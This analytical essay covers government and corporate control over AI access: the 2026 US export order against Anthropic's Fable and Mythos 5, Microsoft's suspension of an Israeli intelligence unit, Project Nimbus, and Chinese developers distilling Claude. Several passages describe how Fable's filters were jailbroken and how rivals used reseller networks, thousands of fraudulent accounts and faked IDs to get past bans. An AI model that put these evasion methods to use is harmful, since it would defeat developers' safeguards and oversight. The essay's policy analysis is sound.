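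A better argument for the government is that the Amazon researchers obtained what Fable's filters were supposed to block, and somebody who gets past a filter once may get further next time. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests, as a safety margin, and that the researchers had got only into this margin. It also conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. A government could reasonably decide that this risk was too high for a model that can break into most software. But the risk also comes from American criminals, and from other developers' models as they catch up, so it is a poor reason for a nationality rule that applied to one company.

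A jailbreak of Fable also does not explain the ban on Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity filters to get around. That ban concerned which organisations had the model. Semafor reported that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern matches Lutnick's stated fear that the model would be diverted to foreign military intelligence, and the approved list of June 26 addressed it directly.

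Some observers suspected a motive unrelated to safety. The administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. These facts give the suspicion some support, but Hegseth did not issue the order, and Lutnick lifted it in under three weeks, which seems unlikely if the aim was to punish Anthropic.

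### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also raises more false alarms, which interrupt ordinary coding and debugging. If weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic maintained, the change improved safety very little, though it gave the government a fix to cite.

The promises about future conduct matter more. Anthropic offered four:

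- to give the government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, where a model advances abilities relevant to national security
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to set up dedicated research teams for shared priorities and provide computing power for government tests
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

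Lutnick described the agreement in firmer terms. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), he wrote that he was lifting the controls because Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or circumstances changed.

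Anthropic had already been willing to do some of this. It had let the government test models for nearly two years, and Amodei had argued earlier in June that the state should be able to block a dangerous release through a fair process. But no statute required Anthropic to make these promises, and it was now making them under threat. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not welcome the risk of another shutdown.

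The government kept its influence over Mythos 5 even after it dropped the licence requirement. On July 1, only US organisations the government had approved could use the model. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about readmitting the rest of Glasswing's members, although it could legally have restored them all that morning.

### Why hosting made the order work

Anthropic could withdraw Fable because every request, from any country, had to reach computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. One letter from the US government to Anthropic in San Francisco was enough to stop people in Berlin and Seoul from using the model, without help from the German or South Korean governments. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026),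 the shutdown also set back allies' cyber defences.

The control that lets a developer enforce its own restrictions therefore also lets a government impose others, and a developer within that government's reach cannot easily avoid this. Anthropic could not shut down the Pentagon's copies of Claude, so a similar order to Anthropic about Claude Gov could not have taken effect until the Pentagon switched off its own systems.

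Hosting also made the order reversible. Fable's users lost 19 days of access, which was expensive for some of them, but the model came back unchanged except for its filters. Reversibility is a limited argument for acting on uncertain evidence, because a shutdown stops defenders from finding and repairing flaws while attackers keep working with other tools. Officials may also be tempted to use a power often if they can easily use and withdraw it.

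If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, the order three days later would have come too late to recall the copies. Lutnick could still have told Anthropic to stop offering the model and pressed American cloud companies and download sites to remove it. But if 10,000 people had downloaded the weights and 99.9% of them had deleted their copies when asked, ten copies would have remained, and any of their owners could have made more. Most ordinary users would still have lost the model, because running one so large takes expensive computers. The foreign intelligence services Lutnick said he was worried about would have kept it.

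The legal case for the order would also have been weaker if the weights had been published. The export regulations exempt software already in wide circulation. Anthropic could plausibly have tried to use that exemption even for hosted Fable, but it would have fitted published weights far better. The argument about jailbreaks would have been pointless, since nobody who holds the weights needs a jailbreak.

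### Other developers and later rules

OpenAI received no export order, but on June 26, the day Lutnick approved the Mythos list, it released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the government had approved. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the administration had asked for this limit and that OpenAI called it temporary. Altman wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The request was probably difficult to refuse, because OpenAI's closest competitor had just lost its best product for two weeks.

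Cooperation is voluntary in principle. An executive order President Trump signed on June 2 invited developers to give the government a model up to 30 days before release. It gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In July, however, Kessler told Congress that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a developer's models if it skipped the voluntary route, and that the industry now knew it, S&P Global reported. A developer that declines the review therefore risks an order like the one Anthropic received.

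Outsiders cannot read the terms of the review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September. In November, the White House declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would leave out cheaper models with openly available weights. Those models may be less dangerous, but the government could not withdraw them if exempting them proved to be a mistake.

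Commerce has since issued a rule about remote access, but it covers chips, not models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on November 19. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The licence is for transferring the chips, and the remote use matters only as the purpose of the transfer. The rule also formally deleted the only published export control written specifically for AI models, five months after Commerce had used a private letter to shut down two of them. That control was a list entry for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and its successor had declined to enforce.

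## Cloud providers between developer and state: Microsoft, Google and Israel

Anthropic could obey the June export order because it controlled access to Fable. But when a developer sells through a cloud, often only the cloud company deals with the customer. During the war in Gaza, the Israeli military bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft, and OpenAI said it had no partnership with the military. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit over suspected mass surveillance. Google and Amazon, which supply the Israeli government's main cloud, had reportedly signed a contract that forbids them from doing the same.

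### Whose terms apply

A ministry that buys a model through a cloud provider accepts the provider's rules, but whether the developer's usage policy also binds it depends on how the two companies have arranged the sale. Anthropic's policy binds customers on Amazon's Bedrock, and Anthropic published similar terms for Google's cloud in 2024. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the provider's rules matter most. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, lists Microsoft's terms of service, Acceptable Use Policy and code of conduct for AI services as the rules that applied to the Israeli defence ministry, and does not mention OpenAI.

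In both arrangements, the developer sees little of how customers use its model. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for Azure, OpenAI did not receive customers' prompts, and some customers could apply to opt out of human review. Anthropic does not receive customers' prompts on Bedrock either. If an Azure customer used a model for something OpenAI forbids, OpenAI would probably have to learn about it from Microsoft or press reports.

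A customer that breaks the rules is accountable to the cloud provider under their contract, and the provider can suspend it. The provider also takes most of the blame for misuse. Regulators, shareholders and protesters go to the provider because it bills the customer and runs the machines. A developer can truthfully say it has no relationship with the customer, but that also means it can't directly investigate or refuse the customer.

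### What the Israeli military bought

In February 2025, Associated Press reporters Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) published figures from internal company data in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*. They found that by March 2024, the Israeli military's use of the two companies' AI was nearly 200 times its level before the week of Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. By July 2024, the military had doubled the data it kept on Microsoft's servers, to more than 13.6 petabytes.

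An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that he used Azure to search huge collections of text for terms and patterns. For example, he could find people giving each other directions, and the military could then use its own AI systems to work out the location. Much of the text came from intercepted calls and messages that Azure had transcribed and translated.

The 200-fold rise is less informative than it sounds, because the starting level may have been tiny and the figure combines Microsoft's products with OpenAI's. The data also do not show which OpenAI models the military used. OpenAI's terms barred military use until early 2024, and Mednick and colleagues describe heavy use of its models since the October attack, so some of that use may have come while OpenAI still prohibited it. If so, the ban had no visible effect on a military that was buying from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest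 investor.

Israel's military declined to answer detailed questions about commercial AI. It said its analysts examine proposed targets independently, together with senior officers, and that AI makes intelligence more accurate and has often helped minimise civilian casualties. It also said someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations. But one intelligence officer told the reporters he had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew.

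### Why the first review found no breach

In a public reply in May 2025, Microsoft acknowledged selling advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025). Microsoft (2025) said that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms.

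This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the terms as Microsoft described them, which prohibit using its services "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". A military that uses Azure to help choose a target violates the literal wording of that rule. Either Microsoft interpreted the rule much more narrowly, or its reviewers never confirmed what the intelligence officer had told the Associated Press.

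Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. It also could not see into the Israeli government's main cloud, which other companies ran. Neither limit explains why the review missed a large surveillance archive on Microsoft's own computers.

The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed that archive on August 6, 2025, reporting that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, had been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), the unit had used a separate, customised area of Azure since 2022, and its system captured millions of mobile calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Leaked Microsoft documents indicated that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were stored in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, though it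 was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200.

Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes. According to Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025), the military also reportedly used the stored information to blackmail or detain people, or to justify killings afterwards. Microsoft said its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store.

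### How Microsoft enforced a rule without reading the data

Nine days after the report, Microsoft opened a second review, overseen by the law firm Covington & Burling. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff that the investigators had examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files. Smith said Microsoft's records supported parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

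Microsoft announced on September 25 that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for one unit. It discussed the decision with the ministry and gave officials a chance to show that the unit's use had complied with the terms. Microsoft therefore needed only enough evidence to ask for an explanation, and the right to stop service if the answer did not satisfy it, without having to prove exactly what was in the archive.

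Many of the records that persuaded Microsoft in September must have existed in May. But a bill for storage in the Netherlands looks much the same whether the customer stores payroll files or phone calls. Smith thanked The Guardian because its outside sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

Those commitments protect other customers too. Hospitals, law firms and human rights groups use the same cloud, and they would have reason to leave if Microsoft opened customers' files whenever a newspaper made an accusation. If a company reads one customer's files, a government could also press it to read another's. The drawback of Microsoft's approach is that a customer can conceal a forbidden use for years if its bills look ordinary and nobody reports it. Asking an unusually large military customer to explain its storage before signing, and again each year,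 would reduce that risk without opening any files.

### Who pushed Microsoft to act

The journalists' work appears to have prompted the suspension. Staff had been protesting for months before August, and the first review had ended without a suspension. The Guardian's report identified a particular unit, a kind of data and a country where Microsoft could look for it. Smith's thanks are good evidence that the reporting mattered, since a company president has little reason to credit a newspaper for exposing his company.

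Employees and activists put pressure on Microsoft. A group called No Azure for Apartheid campaigned against the contracts, and protesters interrupted speeches at Microsoft's developer conference in May. In late August they occupied Smith's office, according to The National (2026). Microsoft fired two employees over the occupation. The protests may have made the company act faster, but the published evidence is not enough to separate their effect from that of the report.

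Investors had less influence on this decision. In December, more than two months after the suspension, shareholders rejected a proposal to assess Microsoft's human rights checks. Outside pressure continued in October, when Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups published a letter urging Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to serious abuses by Israeli government bodies. At that point the company had disabled services for only one unit.

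Israel's choice of a Dutch data centre also exposed Microsoft to European law, which gave European regulators a possible way to intervene in an Israeli surveillance programme. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, from May 2026, reports that the company feared legal and regulatory trouble in Europe because some military units had used servers there in ways that broke its terms.

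### What Microsoft's own staff could not or did not report

A cloud provider's headquarters may know less about a customer than its local sales office does. In May 2026 Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left after an internal investigation. Globes reports that investigators examined whether the Israeli office had been fully open with headquarters about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the office's governance department also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli business. Microsoft declined to comment to Globes on these claims, so they rest largely on unnamed sources.

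Microsoft's June summary does not mention the departures, but it promises a review of how the company manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. The Decoder, citing The Guardian, reports that investigators had also considered whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties between Microsoft and the military. Like OpenAI's cleared staff at the Pentagon, even an employee with no such conflict may be legally barred from telling managers about a forbidden use.

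In the summary, Microsoft also promises to strengthen its checks before signing national security contracts, review its policies when circumstances change, give employees more guidance and let them report misuse of technology anonymously. The reporting channel may help most, because people with inside knowledge exposed the archive. The checks before signing could matter even more if Microsoft uses them to turn contracts down, but it does not say in the summary when it would do so.

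### Where the data went

The restriction held on Azure but probably did not end the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after the newspaper published its investigation, and its sources said that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft's June summary also mentions reports of a planned move to a competitor. Neither account proves that the data reached Amazon.

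Fifty days passed between The Guardian's report and Microsoft's announcement. At 100 gigabits a second, which a large cloud customer can arrange, copying 11,500 terabytes takes about 11 days. A provider that investigates in public therefore gives its customer time to move its data. An immediate freeze would have kept the data in place but punished the customer before Microsoft had checked the allegation.

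Unit 8200 and other Israeli military customers looked for alternatives to Microsoft. Globes cites estimates that Israeli defence units moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google in the following months and left Microsoft mostly with simpler products such as desktop software. Moving a phone-call archive is expensive, but the military could move it to Amazon or Google, whose government contract was designed to prevent them from doing what Microsoft had done.

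### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government from data centres inside Israel. The digital rights group EFF quotes the finance ministry's announcement that the project would serve "the government, the defense establishment and others". *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies.

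Leaked documents described in a +972 Magazine article, which The Wire republished, appear to show that the contract forbids the companies to impose a suspension like Microsoft's, even if Israel violates their terms of service or they change their policies. A company that did so would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains exceptions.

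Google bid for the Project Nimbus contract despite a warning from one of its own lawyers. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes a December 2020 email in which the lawyer, Edward du Boulay, told executives that Google would have to accept non-negotiable terms favourable to the government. Israel could change the contract unilaterally, he wrote, and Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted uses.

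Google has repeatedly said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the contract is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work involving weapons or intelligence. But The Intercept found an overview on Israel's procurement website saying that "Adjusted Terms of Service" are the only terms that apply, and that the government may use any service in the companies' catalogue however it likes. Google did not explain the discrepancy. Israel's finance ministry refused to release the adjusted terms because they are confidential.

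The procurement document is better evidence of what Israel is allowed to do than a spokesperson's description of the contract's purpose, because a contract can permit military use even if the parties expected mostly civilian work. Google could be right that the adjusted terms repeat some of its usual prohibitions. But if the leaked account is correct, those prohibitions would have little effect, because Google could not suspend a ministry for ignoring them.

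Nimbus also affects developers that never negotiated with Israel. The government can buy other companies' software through a Nimbus marketplace, and a contract document for the marketplace rules out restrictions "of any kind, including 'permitted use' rules". A developer wanting to keep its usage policy would apparently have to keep its product out of that marketplace or persuade Israel to make an exception. To do either, it would first have to know that its cloud partner had agreed to such a clause.

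Another reported clause would weaken foreign courts' control over Israeli data. According to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*, if either company secretly hands over such data under another country's legal order, it must send Israel a payment whose amount identifies that country. Israel would then learn of an order that the court had told the company to keep secret.

Israel understandably wants a dependable supplier. The cloud serves civilian ministries as well as the military, and a foreign company that suspended the whole contract could interrupt access to health records or benefit payments. A state at war would also not want its suppliers' employees to decide which operations may continue, an argument the Pentagon made about Anthropic. But a government could protect essential services by requiring long notice or letting a supplier suspend only the system involved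 in a breach. The reported ban prohibits even a narrow suspension like Microsoft's.

### What Amazon says it cannot see

In November 2026 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* dates the transfer to early 2024, before Microsoft suspended Unit 8200. According to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, a military department planned to analyse the photographs with Rekognition, Amazon's facial-recognition tool. The leaked documents do not show how accurate the matches had to be, whether people reviewed them, or whether any led to an arrest. The Israeli military declined to comment.

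Amazon replied that it had no visibility into customers' workloads, yet it checks traffic to some Claude models on Bedrock for abuse. Its lack of visibility is therefore at least partly a choice about which products to monitor. Privacy is a good reason not to monitor everything, but facial recognition of millions of people under military occupation carries more obvious risks than most chatbot requests. Even if Amazon had noticed this use and objected, the reported Nimbus terms would have left it little power to stop the military.

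Amazon has said less than Google about the contract as a whole. EFF reports that Amazon ignored its letters about human rights safeguards, while Google repeatedly promised to answer but had taken no meaningful action more than a year and a half later. Some Google employees keep pressing the company. Breese reports that Sofia Liguori, an engineer at its AI laboratory DeepMind, challenged Google over Gaza and helped force it to back down on gagging former staff. Microsoft acted on information from insiders, so former employees who are free to speak could help expose misuse at Google too, though this would not give Google a contractual right to act on what they revealed.

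### When an intermediary adds a veto

A cloud provider can block some uses that a model developer cannot. Microsoft could withdraw both the storage that Unit 8200 used for its phone calls and the AI services that processed them, while OpenAI had no control over the storage. A cloud provider is therefore a useful additional check if its rules prohibit the use, it can learn of a breach, and it has kept the right to suspend the customer. Microsoft met all three conditions, although it learned of the breach from journalists.

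Better monitoring achieves very little if a provider gives up the right to suspend customers. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has a 20% chance of discovering a forbidden use. If it suspends half of the offenders it discovers, it cuts off 10% of all offenders. If its contract limits it to suspending 2% of those it discovers, it cuts off only 0.4%.

| Chance of suspending an offender it discovers | Share cut off at 20% discovery | Share cut off at 40% discovery |
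|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Google and Amazon could still break the Nimbus contract and pay the penalties. But an Israeli court could order them to continue, and the data centres and their staff are in Israel. Microsoft ran less risk of such an order because its servers were in the Netherlands.

The difference between the companies may be due as much to luck as to principle. Microsoft also wanted Israeli government business but, according to Globes, failed to win the Nimbus tender. Du Boulay's email suggests that any winner would have had to accept the same terms. If Microsoft had won, it might have had no right to suspend Unit 8200 when The Guardian published its report.

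A developer can keep its veto over how a government uses its model if it acts before the cloud provider signs with that government. It can require the provider to include the developer's usage policy in every contract, report serious breaches, and withdraw the model if a customer will not comply. The provider may refuse, because a government that spends $1.2 billion on cloud services matters more to it than one of the models it offers. The developer must then choose between losing those sales and letting the government use its model without the usual restrictions.

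Microsoft will soon face a similar choice about its own terms. Its contract with Israel's defence ministry is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and Globes reports that both sides want to continue on a smaller scale. Microsoft has already cut off one of the ministry's units, so the ministry has good reason to ask for protections like those in Nimbus.

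## Resellers, false accounts and copied models: access from China

Microsoft knew that Unit 8200 was its customer and could cut the unit off. American AI developers have a harder problem with China, because the customers they refuse there often buy access under someone else's name. Many only want help with their code, but others are rival developers that use Claude, GPT or Gemini to train their own models. These rivals keep what they have copied even if the original developer later finds and closes their accounts.

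### How the restriction widened

By 2025 the leading US developers all restricted access from China, some more strictly than others. Anthropic also excluded Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Qian explains in *How to Use Banned US Models in China* that the Chinese government has explicitly banned only ChatGPT, over political content, but that its national internet filter, the Great Firewall, also blocks Claude and Gemini.

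Anthropic's restriction originally depended on where a customer was, so a Chinese company could buy Claude through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic meant its September 2025 rule on majority-owned firms to end this. It argued that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever it operates, and that a subsidiary could use Claude to help its parent build competing models. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms the rule could affect.

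OpenAI and Google were less strict. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that both had confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as linked to the Chinese military, and Alibaba is contesting its listing. OpenAI said it forbids direct access from China but lets some companies with Chinese backing use its services from permitted countries. US export controls did not prohibit these sales, so a subsidiary that Anthropic refused could lawfully get much the same service from OpenAI or Google.

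### The market in unauthorised access

Claude is popular in China despite the ban. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* quotes academics and engineers who prefer it to Chinese models for writing code. Many people buy access from unauthorised resellers, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations". Qian (2026) describes these as businesses that hold accounts under other names, pass on customers' requests and return the answers. Anthropic sees the reseller's account but cannot tell who is behind it.

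Qian found that resellers typically charged 70% to 90% less than Anthropic. Some pay with stolen cards, and some charge for a leading model but supply a cheaper one. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 resellers. In one test, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with 84% for the real one. Resellers can also save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data.

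In May, Qian could not verify that resellers were doing this systematically. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives examples. It reports that the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors, and that another developer, MiniMax, ran its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic inferred that MiniMax ran it to collect customers' conversations.

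Anthropic is probably not worried about the professors, students and hobbyists who use these resellers, but their money keeps the resellers in business and their requests help to hide those of rival developers. One reseller network that Anthropic found had more than 20,000 false accounts and mixed the two kinds of request. Anthropic's refusal to serve anyone in China has helped create the market that hides these developers, but to admit ordinary users, it would need a reliable way to tell them from its competitors' staff.

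### How distillation copies a model's abilities

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. A company that wants its model to write better code can send the teacher many programming tasks, discard the bad answers and fine-tune the student on the rest. For a task x and a teacher's answer y, the training reduces the loss −ln p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the student would give that answer. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.69. After many thousands of examples, the student also handles new tasks more like the teacher would.

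The teacher can also score several attempts by the student at the same task. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones.

Developers routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives the example of Google, which distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academic researchers often distil commercial models too. Developers mostly accept this, but they object when a competitor does it, which their terms forbid.

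A customer with a false account can use Claude only until Anthropic closes the account. A company that has distilled Claude runs the student model on its own computers, so closing the company's accounts does not affect the student. Anthropic's usage policy does not bind the student's users, and Claude's safeguards do not carry over to it. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied conversations had little to do with those subjects, because the student had picked up general reasoning. If the company publishes the student's weights, nobody can recall them.

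However, as Toner points out, nobody can steal a whole model through distillation. The copying company still needs its own base model, chips and engineers, and its copy goes out of date. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting answers from an older one, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A developer that cuts off this access can therefore still protect its next model, but it no longer controls what a rival learned from the last one.

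### The accusations of February 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought | Evidence linking it to the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | Technical data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
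| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using software tools, vision | The same kind of data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using software tools | Infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions. These are sensible kinds of evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and used the findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

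OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier in a memo to the House committee on China. It wrote that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work and had found new ways to evade OpenAI's defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI first raised the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's memo, describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning. Google recognised the campaign in real time and says it protected the reasoning. Google attributed the attempts to researchers and private companies around the world and did not name a Chinese developer, although Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the House, listed it with Anthropic and xAI among the companies that had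 accused Chinese firms.

None of the three companies Anthropic named had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Alibaba, which Anthropic accused in June, did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In the newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was common across the industry. Anthropic also accused SenseTime three months later.

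Lichtenberg (2026) placed the affair in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard practice. Tian's argument has some force on what counts as standard practice, especially as Anthropic had recently settled a copyright lawsuit brought by authors. The argument does not excuse false identities or stolen payment cards, which would be fraud whatever the buyer did with the answers.

### How much did the copying contribute?

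US security agencies now treat distillation as the main explanation for China's progress in AI. In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency), named six companies and called distillation the "core" of their development strategy. The agencies based this judgment largely on the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns.

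Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, was more sceptical in April. She agreed that the evidence of copying was strong and that copying must have helped Chinese developers. But she thought it was probably not the main reason they keep up, because they also have inventive researchers and may have obtained secrets through hacking or departing employees.

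The published evidence fits Toner's view better. The number of exchanges measures how hard a company tried, but it is weak evidence of how much its model improved. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the accused companies could do for their own models. Anthropic says its own research produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, which makes a large effect plausible. The companies' persistence is also a sign that they found the data useful.

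The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were not released until August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but they cannot have contributed to the R1 that surprised the industry in January 2025. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes a model whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These entries do not disprove the rest of the agencies' account, but they are reasons to be careful with the word "core".

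### Growth after the February bans

The campaigns grew after Anthropic exposed them. In June it told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Its September report attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers, including over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. The DeepSeek figure was about 80 times the total Anthropic had reported for the company in February. Some of the increase may come from better detection, but the ban does not appear to be effective.

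Anthropic also found that Moonshot was secretly using Claude to answer some of its customers. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using its model, Kimi, and saved at least some of the answers for training. One of those people, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single targeted person. DeepSeek did the same with requests from someone handling data from a Russian defence agency. These users reached Claude without trying to, although regional restrictions are meant to keep them out.

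### Why a ban raises the price but leaves the route open

When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second group. A calculation shows why a buyer might find it worthwhile to replace banned accounts. Suppose a company pays 1 cent per exchange and c dollars to replace each false account, and Anthropic bans each account after n exchanges. The average cost of an exchange is then 0.01 + c/n dollars. The prices below are only illustrative, but 1,000 is a realistic value for n, since Anthropic's figures work out at about 670 exchanges per account in February and 1,150 in the June letter.

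| Cost of a new account | Exchanges before a ban | Cost per exchange | Cost of 10 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10,000 | 1.1 cents | $110,000 |
| $10 | 1,000 | 2 cents | $200,000 |
| $50 | 1,000 | 6 cents | $600,000 |
| $50 | 10 | $5.01 | $50.1 million |

Suppose Anthropic detects accounts ten times sooner and identity checks make each account five times as expensive. The buyer's cost rises more than fivefold, to $600,000. That is still far less than the $10 million it would cost to have people write ten million answers at $1 per answer. A student who sends 500 requests a month would pay $30 instead of $5.50 and might well give up. Bans therefore tend to drive away casual users first, while the companies with the most money remain.

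Bans would stop the company only if they came almost immediately, as in the last row, where writing the answers from scratch is cheaper. But a request meant for training often looks innocent on its own. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. A developer that banned accounts after ten such requests would lose many honest customers.

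### Which countermeasures have worked

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI service to check identities this thoroughly. Anthropic bans accounts that fail, but the checks did not prevent Alibaba's campaign, which ran for months afterwards. Qian reports that the resellers' suppliers can fake documents or recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks. Those people risk having their identities reused for other frauds. The checks also miss users whom Anthropic doesn't select, including Qian, who says she has used Claude from mainland China without ever having to prove her identity.

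The evidence is better for safeguards in the model itself. Zhipu, a developer that trades abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities and gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's leading model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards. The safeguards did not protect everything in Fable, since the security agencies say Moonshot took significant data from it to train Kimi K3. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which suggests a short list of approved customers keeps out copiers better than filters on a public service do.

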